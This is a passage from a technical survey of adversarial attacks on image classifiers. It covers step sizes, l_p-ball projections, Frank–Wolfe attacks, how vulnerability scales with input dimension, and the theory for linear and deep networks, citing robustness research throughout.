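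$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

For p = ∞, every coordinate moves up or down by α at each step. After T random moves, its position is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation α√T. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest of d such displacements, and the largest of many normal draws lies near a high quantile of the distribution. This gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}\;\Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/d)},$$

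where $\Phi^{-1}(1-1/d)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/d. It is 3.41 for CIFAR-10 and 4.36 for a 224×224 image. An image with 49 times as many input values therefore needs steps only 22% shorter. When the attacker may change only k independent directions, k takes the place of d.

Godfrey and colleagues double both results to be safe. For p = 1 they use $\alpha = \sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$. The same argument gives this value, after doubling, if every step changes all the values by equal amounts. They use T = 16, which gives step sizes of 0.63ε for $\ell_1$, 0.50ε for $\ell_2$ and, on CIFAR-10, 0.15ε for $\ell_\infty$.

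The assumptions are wrong in several ways, and Godfrey and colleagues treat the argument only as a rough guide. The entries of a single gradient are not independent draws from one distribution, and successive gradients are not independent of each other. If the loss were exactly linear, successive gradients would be identical, the perturbation would move in a straight line, and steps of ε/T would be enough. With T = 16, that is a quarter of the random-walk value before doubling. Mądry and colleagues scaled their steps with 1/T. Real attacks should fall between the linear and random-walk cases.

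The rule for $\ell_\infty$ also sets a weak target, since it only brings the largest entry to ε, while the steepest-ascent step moves every entry that far. If the random-walk model were right, the average entry on CIFAR-10 would move less than a quarter as far as the largest. Rescaling would preserve that ratio however long the steps were, but clipping limits only the entries that exceed ε, so the others can keep moving toward it.

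Other researchers choose the step size by trial. For each budget, Matyasko and Chau tried seven step sizes from ε down to ε/100 and two loss functions in a 500-step PGD attack. For $\ell_1$, they also tried three levels of sparsity, making 42 combinations per budget. Croce and Hein instead start at α = ε, and their algorithm shortens the step during the attack, to no less than ε/10.

### Projecting onto other balls

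For most other values of p, the projection has no simple formula. The nearest point keeps the signs of u, and the magnitude of each non-zero entry satisfies

$$|\delta_i| + \mu\,|\delta_i|^{p-1} = |u_i|,$$

where the multiplier μ is the same for every coordinate and brings the norm to ε. At p = 2 this is ordinary rescaling, and as p falls to 1 it becomes subtraction of a common threshold. At p = 1.5 the equation is quadratic in $\sqrt{|\delta_i|}$, so each entry has an explicit solution once μ is known, but the attacker still has to search for μ.

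In *A unified analysis of convex and non-convex ℓp-ball projection problems*, Won, Lange and Xu (2022) find μ with Newton's method, which converges quickly because there is only one unknown. They warn of numerical trouble near p = 1. In units where ε = 1, an entry of magnitude μ/2 shrinks at p = 1.01 to about $0.5^{100}$, or $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The exact projection at p = 1 would set it to zero.

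### Frank–Wolfe attacks

The Frank–Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, avoids projection altogether. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current perturbed input x + δ.
2. Find the allowed perturbation s that maximises $g^\top s$.
3. Replace δ with (1 − γ)δ + γs, where γ is between 0 and 1.

The new δ lies on the line segment between two allowed points. The ball and the pixel box are both convex, so they contain the whole segment, and δ stays in the allowed set. If the set is just the $\ell_p$ ball, s is the steepest-ascent step with the full budget ε.

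At p = 1, s is a corner of the ball, so each iteration makes at most one new coordinate nonzero. The standard schedule is γ = 2/(t + 2), where t starts at zero, so the first iteration moves all the way to a corner. After four iterations, the four corners have weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in the order the attack chose them.

*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares the Frank–Wolfe method with PGD at p = 1. On a CIFAR-10 model with 94.37% clean accuracy, ten Frank–Wolfe iterations at ε = 64/255 lowered accuracy to 92.08%, while ten PGD steps lowered it only to 94.19%. Both effects are small because ε is about a fiftieth of the customary 12.

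The Frank–Wolfe perturbations changed 2.78 values on average, and the PGD perturbations changed 2,957 out of 3,072. An $\ell_1$ projection normally produces many zeros, but not after a sign step from zero, because that step gives every entry the same magnitude. If Korotkova and Katrutsa used sign steps, their comparison mostly shows that sign steps work badly for $\ell_1$. One PGD step took 128 times as long as one Frank–Wolfe iteration, but this does not show that projection is slow, because FGSM, which has no $\ell_1$ projection, took nearly as long as PGD. On a larger model, five iterations took 2.09 seconds with PGD and 1.94 seconds with Frank–Wolfe.

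The method is more useful for values of p between 1 and 2, where projection is harder. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) developed a version called Auto-Frank-Wolfe for every p above 1. They wanted to explain classifiers' decisions by changing an image until the classifier assigned it to a chosen class, so they maximised that class's probability.

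### The step inside the pixel box

Earlier Frank–Wolfe attacks found s by solving the linear problem over the ℓp ball alone, then clipped the image to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping wastes the part of the norm budget used for changes that push pixels outside this range. Boreiko and colleagues avoid this by solving the linear problem over the intersection of the ball and the box of valid pixel values.

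To derive their step, let $c_i$ be the room that coordinate i has in its useful direction. This is $1 - x_i$ if $g_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if it is negative. The sign of $\delta_i$ should match that of $g_i$, so only the magnitudes $a_i = |\delta_i|$ remain to be found:

$$\max_a \sum_i |g_i|\,a_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i a_i^p \le \varepsilon^p,\quad 0 \le a_i \le c_i.$$

Suppose the budget is too small to push every coordinate to its limit. For a coordinate with room to spare, a little more change must gain as much per unit of budget as it would anywhere else. With a multiplier μ as the common price of the budget, this condition is $|g_i| = p\mu\,a_i^{p-1}$. A coordinate whose solution would exceed $c_i$ stops there, so

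$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\min\left\{c_i,\ \left(\frac{|g_i|}{p\mu}\right)^{1/(p-1)}\right\}.$$

Raising μ shrinks the perturbation, so exactly one value of μ uses the full budget. The attacker can find it by sorting the values of μ at which coordinates reach their limits, which takes O(d log d) time. Without the box constraint, the formula reduces to the earlier steepest-ascent step.

For example, let p = 1.5, ε = 1, g = (3, −2, 1) and x = (0.8, 0.9, 0.5). The best step under the norm limit alone is (0.83, −0.37, 0.09), but the first pixel can rise by only 0.2. Clipping reduces the step to (0.20, −0.37, 0.09), for a gain of 1.43. The box-limited formula uses the remaining budget on the other two pixels, giving (0.20, −0.87, 0.22) and a gain of 2.55.

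In tests by Boreiko and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with p = 2, the improvement over clipping was consistent but small. An $\ell_2$ step usually spreads the change over many pixels, so fewer of them reach their limits than when p is close to 1.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) omits the exponent 1/(p − 1) from the formula. Without it, the formula is correct only for p = 2, because unclipped entries would be proportional to the gradient at every p. The omission is probably a typing error, because the measured perturbations become much less sparse as p rises, which would be hard to explain if the direction of the step hardly depended on p.

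Auto-Frank-Wolfe also chooses γ automatically, using $\gamma = M/(2+\sqrt{t})$, where M starts at 2 and falls by a quarter whenever progress stalls. (The paper's appendix gives $M/\sqrt{t+2}$, which would start above 1 and could take δ outside the allowed set.) Boreiko and colleagues compared this rule with fixed and decaying schedules on ImageNet at p = 1.5. The rule gave the best result with 75 iterations and the second best with 25 and 125. At p = 2, where projection is easy, Auto-PGD reached slightly higher probabilities than Auto-Frank-Wolfe.

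Boreiko and colleagues settled on p = 1.5 because $\ell_1$ changes produced isolated pixels in unnatural colours and $\ell_2$ changes spread into the background. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged 94 sets of altered images and rated 38.2% of the $\ell_{1.5}$ images realistic, compared with 33.8% for $\ell_2$ and 23.5% for $\ell_1$. The team chose budgets of 50 for $\ell_{1.5}$, 12 for $\ell_2$ and 400 for $\ell_1$ because these worked well on most images, so the ratings may partly reflect the budgets.

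### Varying p from 1 to 2

Duhme and colleagues controlled for the budget more carefully. They attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets, using values of p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, plus 1.01. For each combination of model, dataset and p, they set ε so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its clean value. This made the perturbations about equally effective, so differences between them came from the norm and the search algorithm.

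They measured sparsity in two ways. One was the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. The other was the Hoyer measure,

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1},$$

which is 1 when only one entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same magnitude. It contains the same ratio of norms as the participation ratio $\mathrm{PR}_1$, applied here to the perturbation instead of the gradient. Both measures treat a perturbation as sparse if a few entries hold most of the change, even when the others are not exactly zero. Three further measures recorded smoothness, for example by how much a perturbation changed when blurred.

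As p rose, perturbations generally became smoother and less sparse. Smoothness levelled off at about p = 1.4, while sparsity fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. To find the best compromise, Duhme and colleagues rescaled every measure to a range of 0 to 1 and chose the p with the highest minimum score. The best values were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. Those for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for vision transformers varied more and were usually 1.4 to 1.5. Adversarial training generally raised the best p, in one transformer from 1.3 to 1.7.

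This scoring method is likely to favor a middle value of p. If sparsity falls and smoothness rises with p, each end of the range scores close to zero on one of them. The position of the optimum is therefore more informative than the finding that p = 1 and p = 2 are usually not the best compromise. Duhme and colleagues did not test whether people find the perturbations at p = 1.3 to 1.5 harder to notice.

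Results close to p = 1 are harder to interpret because the algorithm changes there. Duhme and colleagues used Croce and Hein's $\ell_1$ attack at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe from 1.01 upwards, and both sparsity and smoothness jumped between the two. Their text is inconsistent about which attack gives sparser perturbations, but their counts of non-zero pixels suggest that Auto-Frank-Wolfe does for most models. Sparsity also peaked near p = 1.3, which they attribute mainly to the change of algorithm. That change cannot explain the peak, since Auto-Frank-Wolfe produced every perturbation from 1.01 upwards.

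They used no p below 1.01 because smaller values were numerically unstable. The exponent 1/(p − 1) is 100 at p = 1.01 and 1,000 at p = 1.001. A coordinate whose gradient is 90% of another's moves about 0.003% as far at p = 1.01. At p = 1.001 the ratio is about $2 \times 10^{-46}$, which is too small to represent in the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use.

Rounding also affects the counts of non-zero pixels. For any p above 1, the exact step changes every coordinate that has a non-zero gradient and can still move. Many of the zeros at p = 1.01 are therefore likely to be the result of rounding, which makes the pixel counts a poor basis for comparing the two algorithms.

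## How attack strength grows with input dimension

The first-order gain of an attack is $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$. At a fixed budget, it grows with input dimension exactly as fast as the dual norm of the gradient does. If every entry of g has roughly the same size s, the sum inside the norm has d terms of about $s^q$, so

$$\|g\|_q \approx s\,d^{1/q}.$$

The gain grows in proportion to d at p = ∞, where q = 1, and as √d at p = 2. At p = 1, where q is infinite, the exponent of d is zero, so extra input dimensions hardly help the attacker.

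A 224×224 image has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image. The table gives the dual norms for both sizes, assuming the gradient's entries are independent and standard normal.

| p | Dual norm | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | $\lVert g\rVert_1$ | 2,451 | 120,104 | 49-fold |
| 2 | $\lVert g\rVert_2$ | 55.4 | 388 | 7-fold |
| 1 | $\lVert g\rVert_\infty$ | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.24-fold |

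For a vector of d independent standard normal entries, the $\ell_1$ norm is about 0.80d, since the average magnitude of an entry is 0.80. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest magnitude, which grows only as the square root of log d.

Random noise of the same size does far less. If every input moves by ε up or down at random, some changes raise the linearised loss and others lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The net change has a typical size of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, or 55ε for the CIFAR-10 image. The sign step also moves every input by ε, but its effects all add up, raising the linearised loss by 2,451ε, which is 44 times the effect of random noise. For the larger image, the factor is 310. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call this accumulation of small effects the hallmark of adversarial noise.

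### Norm, budget and weights

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to the input dimension d, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to √d. Both considered $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the norm cannot explain the difference. The growth rate also depends on how the budget changes with d and on the size of the model's weights.

The table above keeps ε the same for both images. This is natural at p = ∞, where 8/255 allows the same change to each value in an image of any size. It is less natural at p = 2. Spread over 49 times as many inputs, a budget of 0.5 changes each of them only a seventh as much. The conversion rule $\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$ keeps the change per value constant instead. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, the gain under this rule is

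$$\varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}\,\|g\|_q = \varepsilon_\infty\, d\,\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i |g_i|^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The factor after d is an average of the magnitudes of the gradient's entries. It is the mean at q = 1 and the root mean square at q = 2, and it approaches the largest magnitude as q grows. When the budgets match, p determines only which average applies, and the gain grows in proportion to d for every p as long as that average stays constant. For standard normal entries, the average is 0.80 at p = ∞ and 1 at p = 2, so the $\ell_2$ attack gains 25% more than the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

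Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the eye to notice the ratio of the image's Euclidean length to the perturbation's, and they also use this ratio to justify the rule. An image's length grows as √d, so keeping the ratio constant gives the same rule for p of 2 and above. They extend the argument to p = 1, but it fails there because an $\ell_1$ perturbation can put its whole budget on one value, which makes its Euclidean length $\varepsilon_1$. Keeping the ratio constant would therefore let $\varepsilon_1$ grow only as √d, whereas the rule has it grow as d.

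The budgets used on ImageNet can be as badly matched as the usual CIFAR-10 ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) uses 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 2 for $\ell_2$ and 75 for $\ell_1$, but $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets matched to 4/255 would be 6.1 and 2,361.

Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction rests on the assumption that the gradient's entries stay the same size as d grows, but in standard networks they shrink. A single neuron multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance v, the variance of the output is v times the sum of the squared inputs, which grows in proportion to d. Developers want signals to stay about the same size from layer to layer, so they choose initial weights with a variance proportional to 1/d. The gradient of the neuron's output is its list of weights, so its entries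 have a typical size proportional to 1/√d. The predicted growth in proportion to d therefore becomes growth in proportion to √d.

The next table combines the three effects to show how many times larger the first-order gain becomes when d rises from 3,072 to 150,528, again assuming normally distributed entries.

| Budget | Size of gradient entries | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Constant | 49 | 7 | 1.24 |
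| Matched | Constant | 49 | 49 | 61 |
| Fixed | Proportional to 1/√d | 7 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Matched | Proportional to 1/√d | 7 | 7 | 8.7 |

With weights of the usual size, a larger image is, to first order, no easier to attack under a fixed $\ell_2$ budget and harder to attack under a fixed $\ell_1$ budget. To keep a matched attack from growing stronger with dimension, the entries would have to shrink as fast as 1/d. Smaller initial weights alone cannot achieve this, because the signal would fade from layer to layer and a deep network would not train.

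### A theorem for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the result for one neuron carries over to deep networks before training. With matched budgets,

$$\|g\|_q \propto d^{\,1/q-1/2} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon_p\|g\|_q \propto \sqrt{d}.$$

The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks built from ReLUs, units that set negative signals to zero. It makes these assumptions:

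- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- Neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- Weights have mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. This is a common way to initialise networks.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and two weights at the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- The paths from every input to the output pass through the same combinations of layer sizes. Fully connected networks satisfy this exactly and convolutional ones almost do, apart from effects at the image's edges.

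In the proof, the derivative of an output with respect to one input is a sum over all unblocked paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Squaring this sum and averaging over the random weights makes the cross terms between different paths average to zero, which leaves one term per path. Each neuron on a path multiplies that path's term by 2/n, the variance of its weight, and by 1/2, the probability that its ReLU is active, so the term equals the product of 1/n over the path's neurons.

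This product is also the probability of taking the corresponding path if we walk backwards from the output and, at each neuron, choose one of its n inputs at random. Every walk ends at some input, so the contributions of all paths to all inputs add up to 1, whatever the number and type of layers. The output's gradient therefore has an expected squared $\ell_2$ norm of 1 for any d. By the last assumption, each input has an equal share of 1/d, so a typical entry has size 1/√d. The gradient of the loss combines the gradients of the outputs and scales in the same way.

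The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections lack random weights of the required size. Training also breaks the assumptions about the weights.

Average pooling, which replaces a block of neurons with their mean, is another exception. It gives each of n neurons a weight of 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that each such layer divides the gradient at initialisation by √n. If pooling alone shrank the image to a single value per channel, the growth with d would disappear. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks for each of three ways of shrinking the image: average pooling, max pooling and strided convolutions, which skip positions. Accuracy was similar for all three, and average pooling made the networks more robust. But it helped less than the theory predicts, because after training the gradients were about ten times as large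 as at initialisation.

### Experiments with resized images

To test whether the √d growth survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a block. This raised d up to 64-fold and √d up to 8-fold without adding information. They trained one convolutional network for each combination of image size and PGD adversarial training strength. All networks had the same number of parameters, and each filter's weights were spaced out on larger images so that the filter covered the same part of the picture. They tested the networks with $\ell_\infty$ PGD at a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about 0.2/255.

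After ordinary training, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and the attack changed more predictions on larger images. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size.

When the extra pixels are copies, a network can avoid this growth by averaging each b×b block and classifying the original small image. Each copy would then have 1/b² of the original pixel's gradient, so the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm would stay the same. PGD training also weakened the dependence on d, and eventually removed it as the perturbation budget rose. Accuracy fell little until the dependence was nearly gone. At equal accuracy, the PGD-trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes.

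Real high-resolution images contain detail that small ones lack, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet images in 12 broad classes, shrinking them from 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability again rose with d. But this time, PGD training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones, so reducing d before training would worsen that balance.

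Their measurements also show where the theory is only approximate:

- On training images, the gradients shrank after about 50 epochs and no longer depended on d, even without adversarial training. Only on test images did they keep growing as √d.
- On 256-pixel images, the gradient at the original image was on average half as large as between the image and its perturbed version. The first-order gain therefore captured only about half of the actual rise in loss, even at this small budget.
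- The theory predicts that the ratio of the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm to its $\ell_2$ norm grows as √d. In the trained networks it did not follow this rule exactly.

The experiments used a perturbation budget about one-fortieth of the usual 8/255, so they are good evidence about gradients but weaker evidence about attacks at the usual budgets.

### Later tests

According to the theorem, if $\|g\|_2$ does not depend on d, the Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool a network should not depend on d either. The mean squared change per input value should then fall as 1/d. These predictions can be checked against later researchers' measurements.

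In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured the mean squared change needed to fool each of 192 trained networks on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained each network at one size. The three datasets were images of vegetable seeds, images of 30 kinds of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to their generator. The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped as soon as the network made an error.

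When images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side, d increases 39-fold, so the required change should shrink by a factor of 39. The table shows the factor by which it shrank for undefended networks on two of the datasets.

| Network | Food | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 132 |
| EfficientNet | 14 | 8.4 |
| CLIP encoder with a small classifier | 6.5 | 26 |

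Every network could be fooled by a smaller change at the larger input size, as the theory predicts, but the required change shrank by factors ranging from 6.5 to 132. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 15-fold for seeds, 6-fold for food and 23-fold for AI-generated images. The direction of the effect is therefore much more reliable than its exponent. Three of the four designs started from ImageNet-trained weights and the fourth used a frozen encoder, so none began with the random weights that the theorem assumes.

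In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) derived similar rates for trained two-layer networks from assumptions about the data instead of the initial weights. They assume that the data vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs. If the distances between groups of data points stay about the same as inputs are added, the $\ell_2$ budget sufficient for an attack levels off, while the $\ell_\infty$ budget shrinks roughly as 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. In simulations with a growing number of inputs, multiplying the required $\ell_\infty$ budget by √d reproduced the trend for $\ell_2$, which supports the matching rule. They also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. All reached about 99% accuracy on unperturbed images, but the networks for larger images were more vulnerable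 to $\ell_\infty$ PGD.

Training a new network for each input size changes both the network and the input. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) keeps the network the same, using a detector of images from outside the training classes that takes 384×384 inputs. Attacking the original 32×32 image before enlargement was less effective than attacking the enlarged image directly. However, attacking the smaller image also restricts the attacker to perturbations that enlargement can produce, so the two attacks differ in more than input dimension.

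*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* shows that larger inputs can improve robustness. Its models were trained on 224×224 images and then classified the same pictures at other sizes. The largest convolutional model's accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack changed as follows.

| Pixels per side | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
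| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

When image size increases from 224 to 320 pixels, √d rises by 43%. Robust accuracy nevertheless rose slightly at ε = 4/255 and clearly fell only at 8/255. Larger images are easier to classify correctly, which makes the attack harder, but the extra inputs also strengthen the attack, and this second effect matters more when the budget is large. The weights stayed the same at every size, so this experiment does not test the theorem directly, but it shows that robust accuracy need not fall when the first-order gain grows.

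### The exact result for linear classifiers

When the model is linear, the first-order calculation involves no approximation. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use this to work out when an attack exists. (Their q and q* correspond to p and q.) The classifier has a list of weights w and predicts one of two classes according to the sign of $w^\top x$. A perturbation can change this score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, so an attack exists if and only if

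$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q \ge |w^\top x|.$$

Dividing both sides by $\|w\|_q$ shows that $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_q$ is the smallest $\ell_p$ budget that can change the prediction for x.

If x follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the score is also normal, with variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. The probability that an attack exists is therefore

$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right) - 1,$$

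where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the weights are normally distributed. At p = ∞ and ε = 8/255, an attack exists for 83% of inputs when d = 3,072 and for practically all of them when d = 150,528. At p = 2 and ε = 0.5, one exists for 38% of inputs at both sizes.

These formulas include perturbations that change the true class as well as the prediction. Vilucchio and colleagues mainly study attacks that leave the true class alone. If the true class depends on $w_\star^\top x$ for some other list of weights $w_\star$, they require δ to be at right angles to $w_\star$, so that this score stays the same. Adding any multiple of $w_\star$ to w then has no effect on what the attacker can achieve. The dual norm of w gives way in both formulas to

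$$\min_{\nu}\,\|w - \nu w_\star\|_q .$$

This is never larger than $\|w\|_q$, and is smaller when w and $w_\star$ are well aligned. At p = 2, if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, an attack that preserves the true score is as strong as an unrestricted attack with 44% of the budget. For a given alignment, the restriction reduces the attack's strength by a constant factor and does not change how it grows with d.

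To study that growth, Vilucchio and colleagues set the covariance to the identity matrix divided by d, which keeps the Euclidean length of the input at about 1. For weights spread over all the inputs, the fraction inside Φ then grows as $\varepsilon d^{1/q}$, so the critical budget is of order

$$\varepsilon \sim d^{-1/q}.$$

The perturbation budget at which attacks start to succeed scales as 1/d for p = ∞ and 1/√d for p = 2, where d is the input dimension. As d grows, attacks become ineffective if the budget shrinks faster than this and succeed on almost every input if it shrinks more slowly.

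Image values do not shrink as the image gets larger. In units where each value keeps the same variance, these budgets are √d times larger, so the critical budget is 1/√d for p = ∞ and constant for p = 2. This agrees with the theorem for deep networks. The critical budgets also follow the matching rule, because $d^{-1/q}$ equals $d^{1/p}$ divided by d. Vilucchio and colleagues found that $\ell_2$ attacks caused more errors than $\ell_\infty$ attacks with budgets matched this way. Their formula contains the same factors of 1 and 0.80 that normally distributed gradient entries give.

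The scaling assumes p > 1. At p = 1, $d^{-1/q}$ equals 1 for every d, so the scaling omits the logarithmic growth of the largest weight.

They also calculated the errors of trained classifiers when the number of training examples n grows in proportion to d. Simulations with d = 500 already matched the formulas closely. More examples per input dimension made the classifiers more robust, because their weights came closer to $w_\star$. But when $w_\star$ can take any direction, no training method recovers it exactly from a finite number of examples per dimension, so the classifiers remain somewhat vulnerable to attacks that preserve the true class.

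### Why a small dual norm protects a model

An attack can change a linear classifier's decision when $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$ exceeds $|w^\top x|$. Halving every weight halves both, so shrinking $w$ uniformly doesn't protect the classifier. A penalty on the dual norm $\|w\|_q$ works because the training loss also falls as the score for the correct class rises. Minimising the two together tends to produce weights that give large scores with a small dual norm, which puts inputs further from the decision boundary in the attacker's norm.

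For p = ∞ the penalty is on the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, which tends to set many of them to zero. An attacker gains nothing by changing an input whose weight is zero. If a classifier gives equal weight to 100 of its 3,072 inputs and zero to the rest, $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ is 10, compared with 55 if all the weights were equal. In the example with independent inputs and ε = 8/255, this would reduce the share of data points for which an attack exists from 92% to 25%. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) links $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training to LASSO, a standard statistical method that penalises the $\ell_1$ norm.

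In regression, where the model predicts a number, the size of the weights matters directly. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, assume that the correct value is $w_0^\top x$. The attacker can push the prediction further from it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, in whichever direction the error already lies. For normally distributed inputs, the average squared error under attack is

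$$R^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon R\,\|w\|_q + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_q^2,$$

where R is the root-mean-square error without an attack. Even the correct weights have an error of $\varepsilon^2\|w_0\|_q^2$ under attack, so a model can benefit from accepting some ordinary error in return for a smaller dual norm. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that minimising the simpler expression $(R + \varepsilon\|w\|_q)^2$ comes within about 11% of the lowest possible error under attack.

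The protection also has to suit the attacker's norm. Ordinary gradient descent, stopped at the right time, keeps the Euclidean norm of the weights small. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that its error against $\ell_2$ attacks is at most 1.69 times the lowest possible, but that this factor can be arbitrarily large against attacks whose norm scales some directions differently from others.

Deep networks have no single list of weights to penalise, so developers penalise the gradient of the loss instead. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, penalties on the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms worked almost equally well when the budgets were matched, because the two norms rose and fell together. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a simplified $\ell_1$ penalty came within 5% of the best robust accuracy on ImageNet without training on any perturbed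 images. It also reports that the gradients of robust vision transformers had an $\ell_1$ norm about a hundredth of that in ordinary models of the same design. This reduction is much larger than the sevenfold increase the √d law predicts between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

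## Attacks that may change only some of the inputs

Some attackers can change only some of a model's inputs, for example when the model combines readings from several sensors and the attacker can tamper with only one. Godfrey and colleagues measured how much such a restriction protects a model. They kept the network and its input dimension d fixed and let the attacker change the input only along k randomly chosen independent directions, whereas Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied d.

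For p above 1, Godfrey and colleagues conclude that the attack success rate depends on ε and k only through one number, the effective budget

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^{1/q}.$$

A restricted attack should succeed about as often as an unrestricted one whose budget is $\varepsilon(k/d)^{1/q}$, which equals ε when k = d. This rule was derived from a linear classifier and tested on neural networks at p = 2 and p = ∞. The case p = 1 behaves differently and needs its own analysis.

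### The distance to the boundary

Take a linear classifier that predicts one of two classes from the sign of $w^\top x + b$. The attacker may change only the k inputs in a set S, and $w_S$ is the list of weights on those inputs. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of these inputs changes the score by at most $\|w_S\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, and the steepest-ascent step on S, with its sign chosen to reduce the score's magnitude, achieves this maximum. To reach the decision boundary, the perturbation has to cancel the whole score, so the smallest one that succeeds has norm

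$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w_S\|_q}.$$

If every weight in S is zero and x is not already on the boundary, no budget is large enough. Otherwise, the restriction changes only the denominator, because the attacker has fewer weights to use but must still cancel a score that depends on all d inputs.

Godfrey and colleagues prove the same lemma with Lagrange multipliers. Their version also covers subspaces that mix several inputs, provided that each perturbation can be described by k numbers with the same $\ell_p$ norm. This is always possible at p = 2, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. For other values of p, the subspace must consist of changes to k individual inputs. For example, a step of Euclidean length 1 along the diagonal between two inputs has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of only 0.71.

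### Averaging over random subsets

The remaining step is to estimate $\|w_S\|_q$ when S is random. Each input has a probability k/d of being in S, so the average of the q-th power is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_S\|_q^q = \frac{k}{d}\,\|w\|_q^q .$$

Godfrey and colleagues then take the q-th root of both sides and treat $(k/d)^{1/q}\|w\|_q$ as the average dual norm. This is exact at p = ∞, where q = 1 and the root has no effect. For larger q it is an approximation that tends to overestimate what the restricted attacker can do, because the average of a root is at most the root of the average.

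The earlier gradient, g = (3, −2, 1, 0), has only six possible pairs of coordinates when k = 2, so it can be checked by hand. The table compares the average dual norm over these pairs with the approximation.

| p | q | Average over the six pairs | $(k/d)^{1/q}\lVert g\rVert_q$ | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.65 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.40 | 2.62 | 9% |
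| 1.1 | 11 | 2.33 | 2.82 | 21% |

With thousands of inputs and an evenly spread gradient, the error at p = 2 is negligible. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the error is roughly 1/(4k), where k is the number of inputs the attacker may change. This is less than 1% even when the attacker may change only 31 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values.

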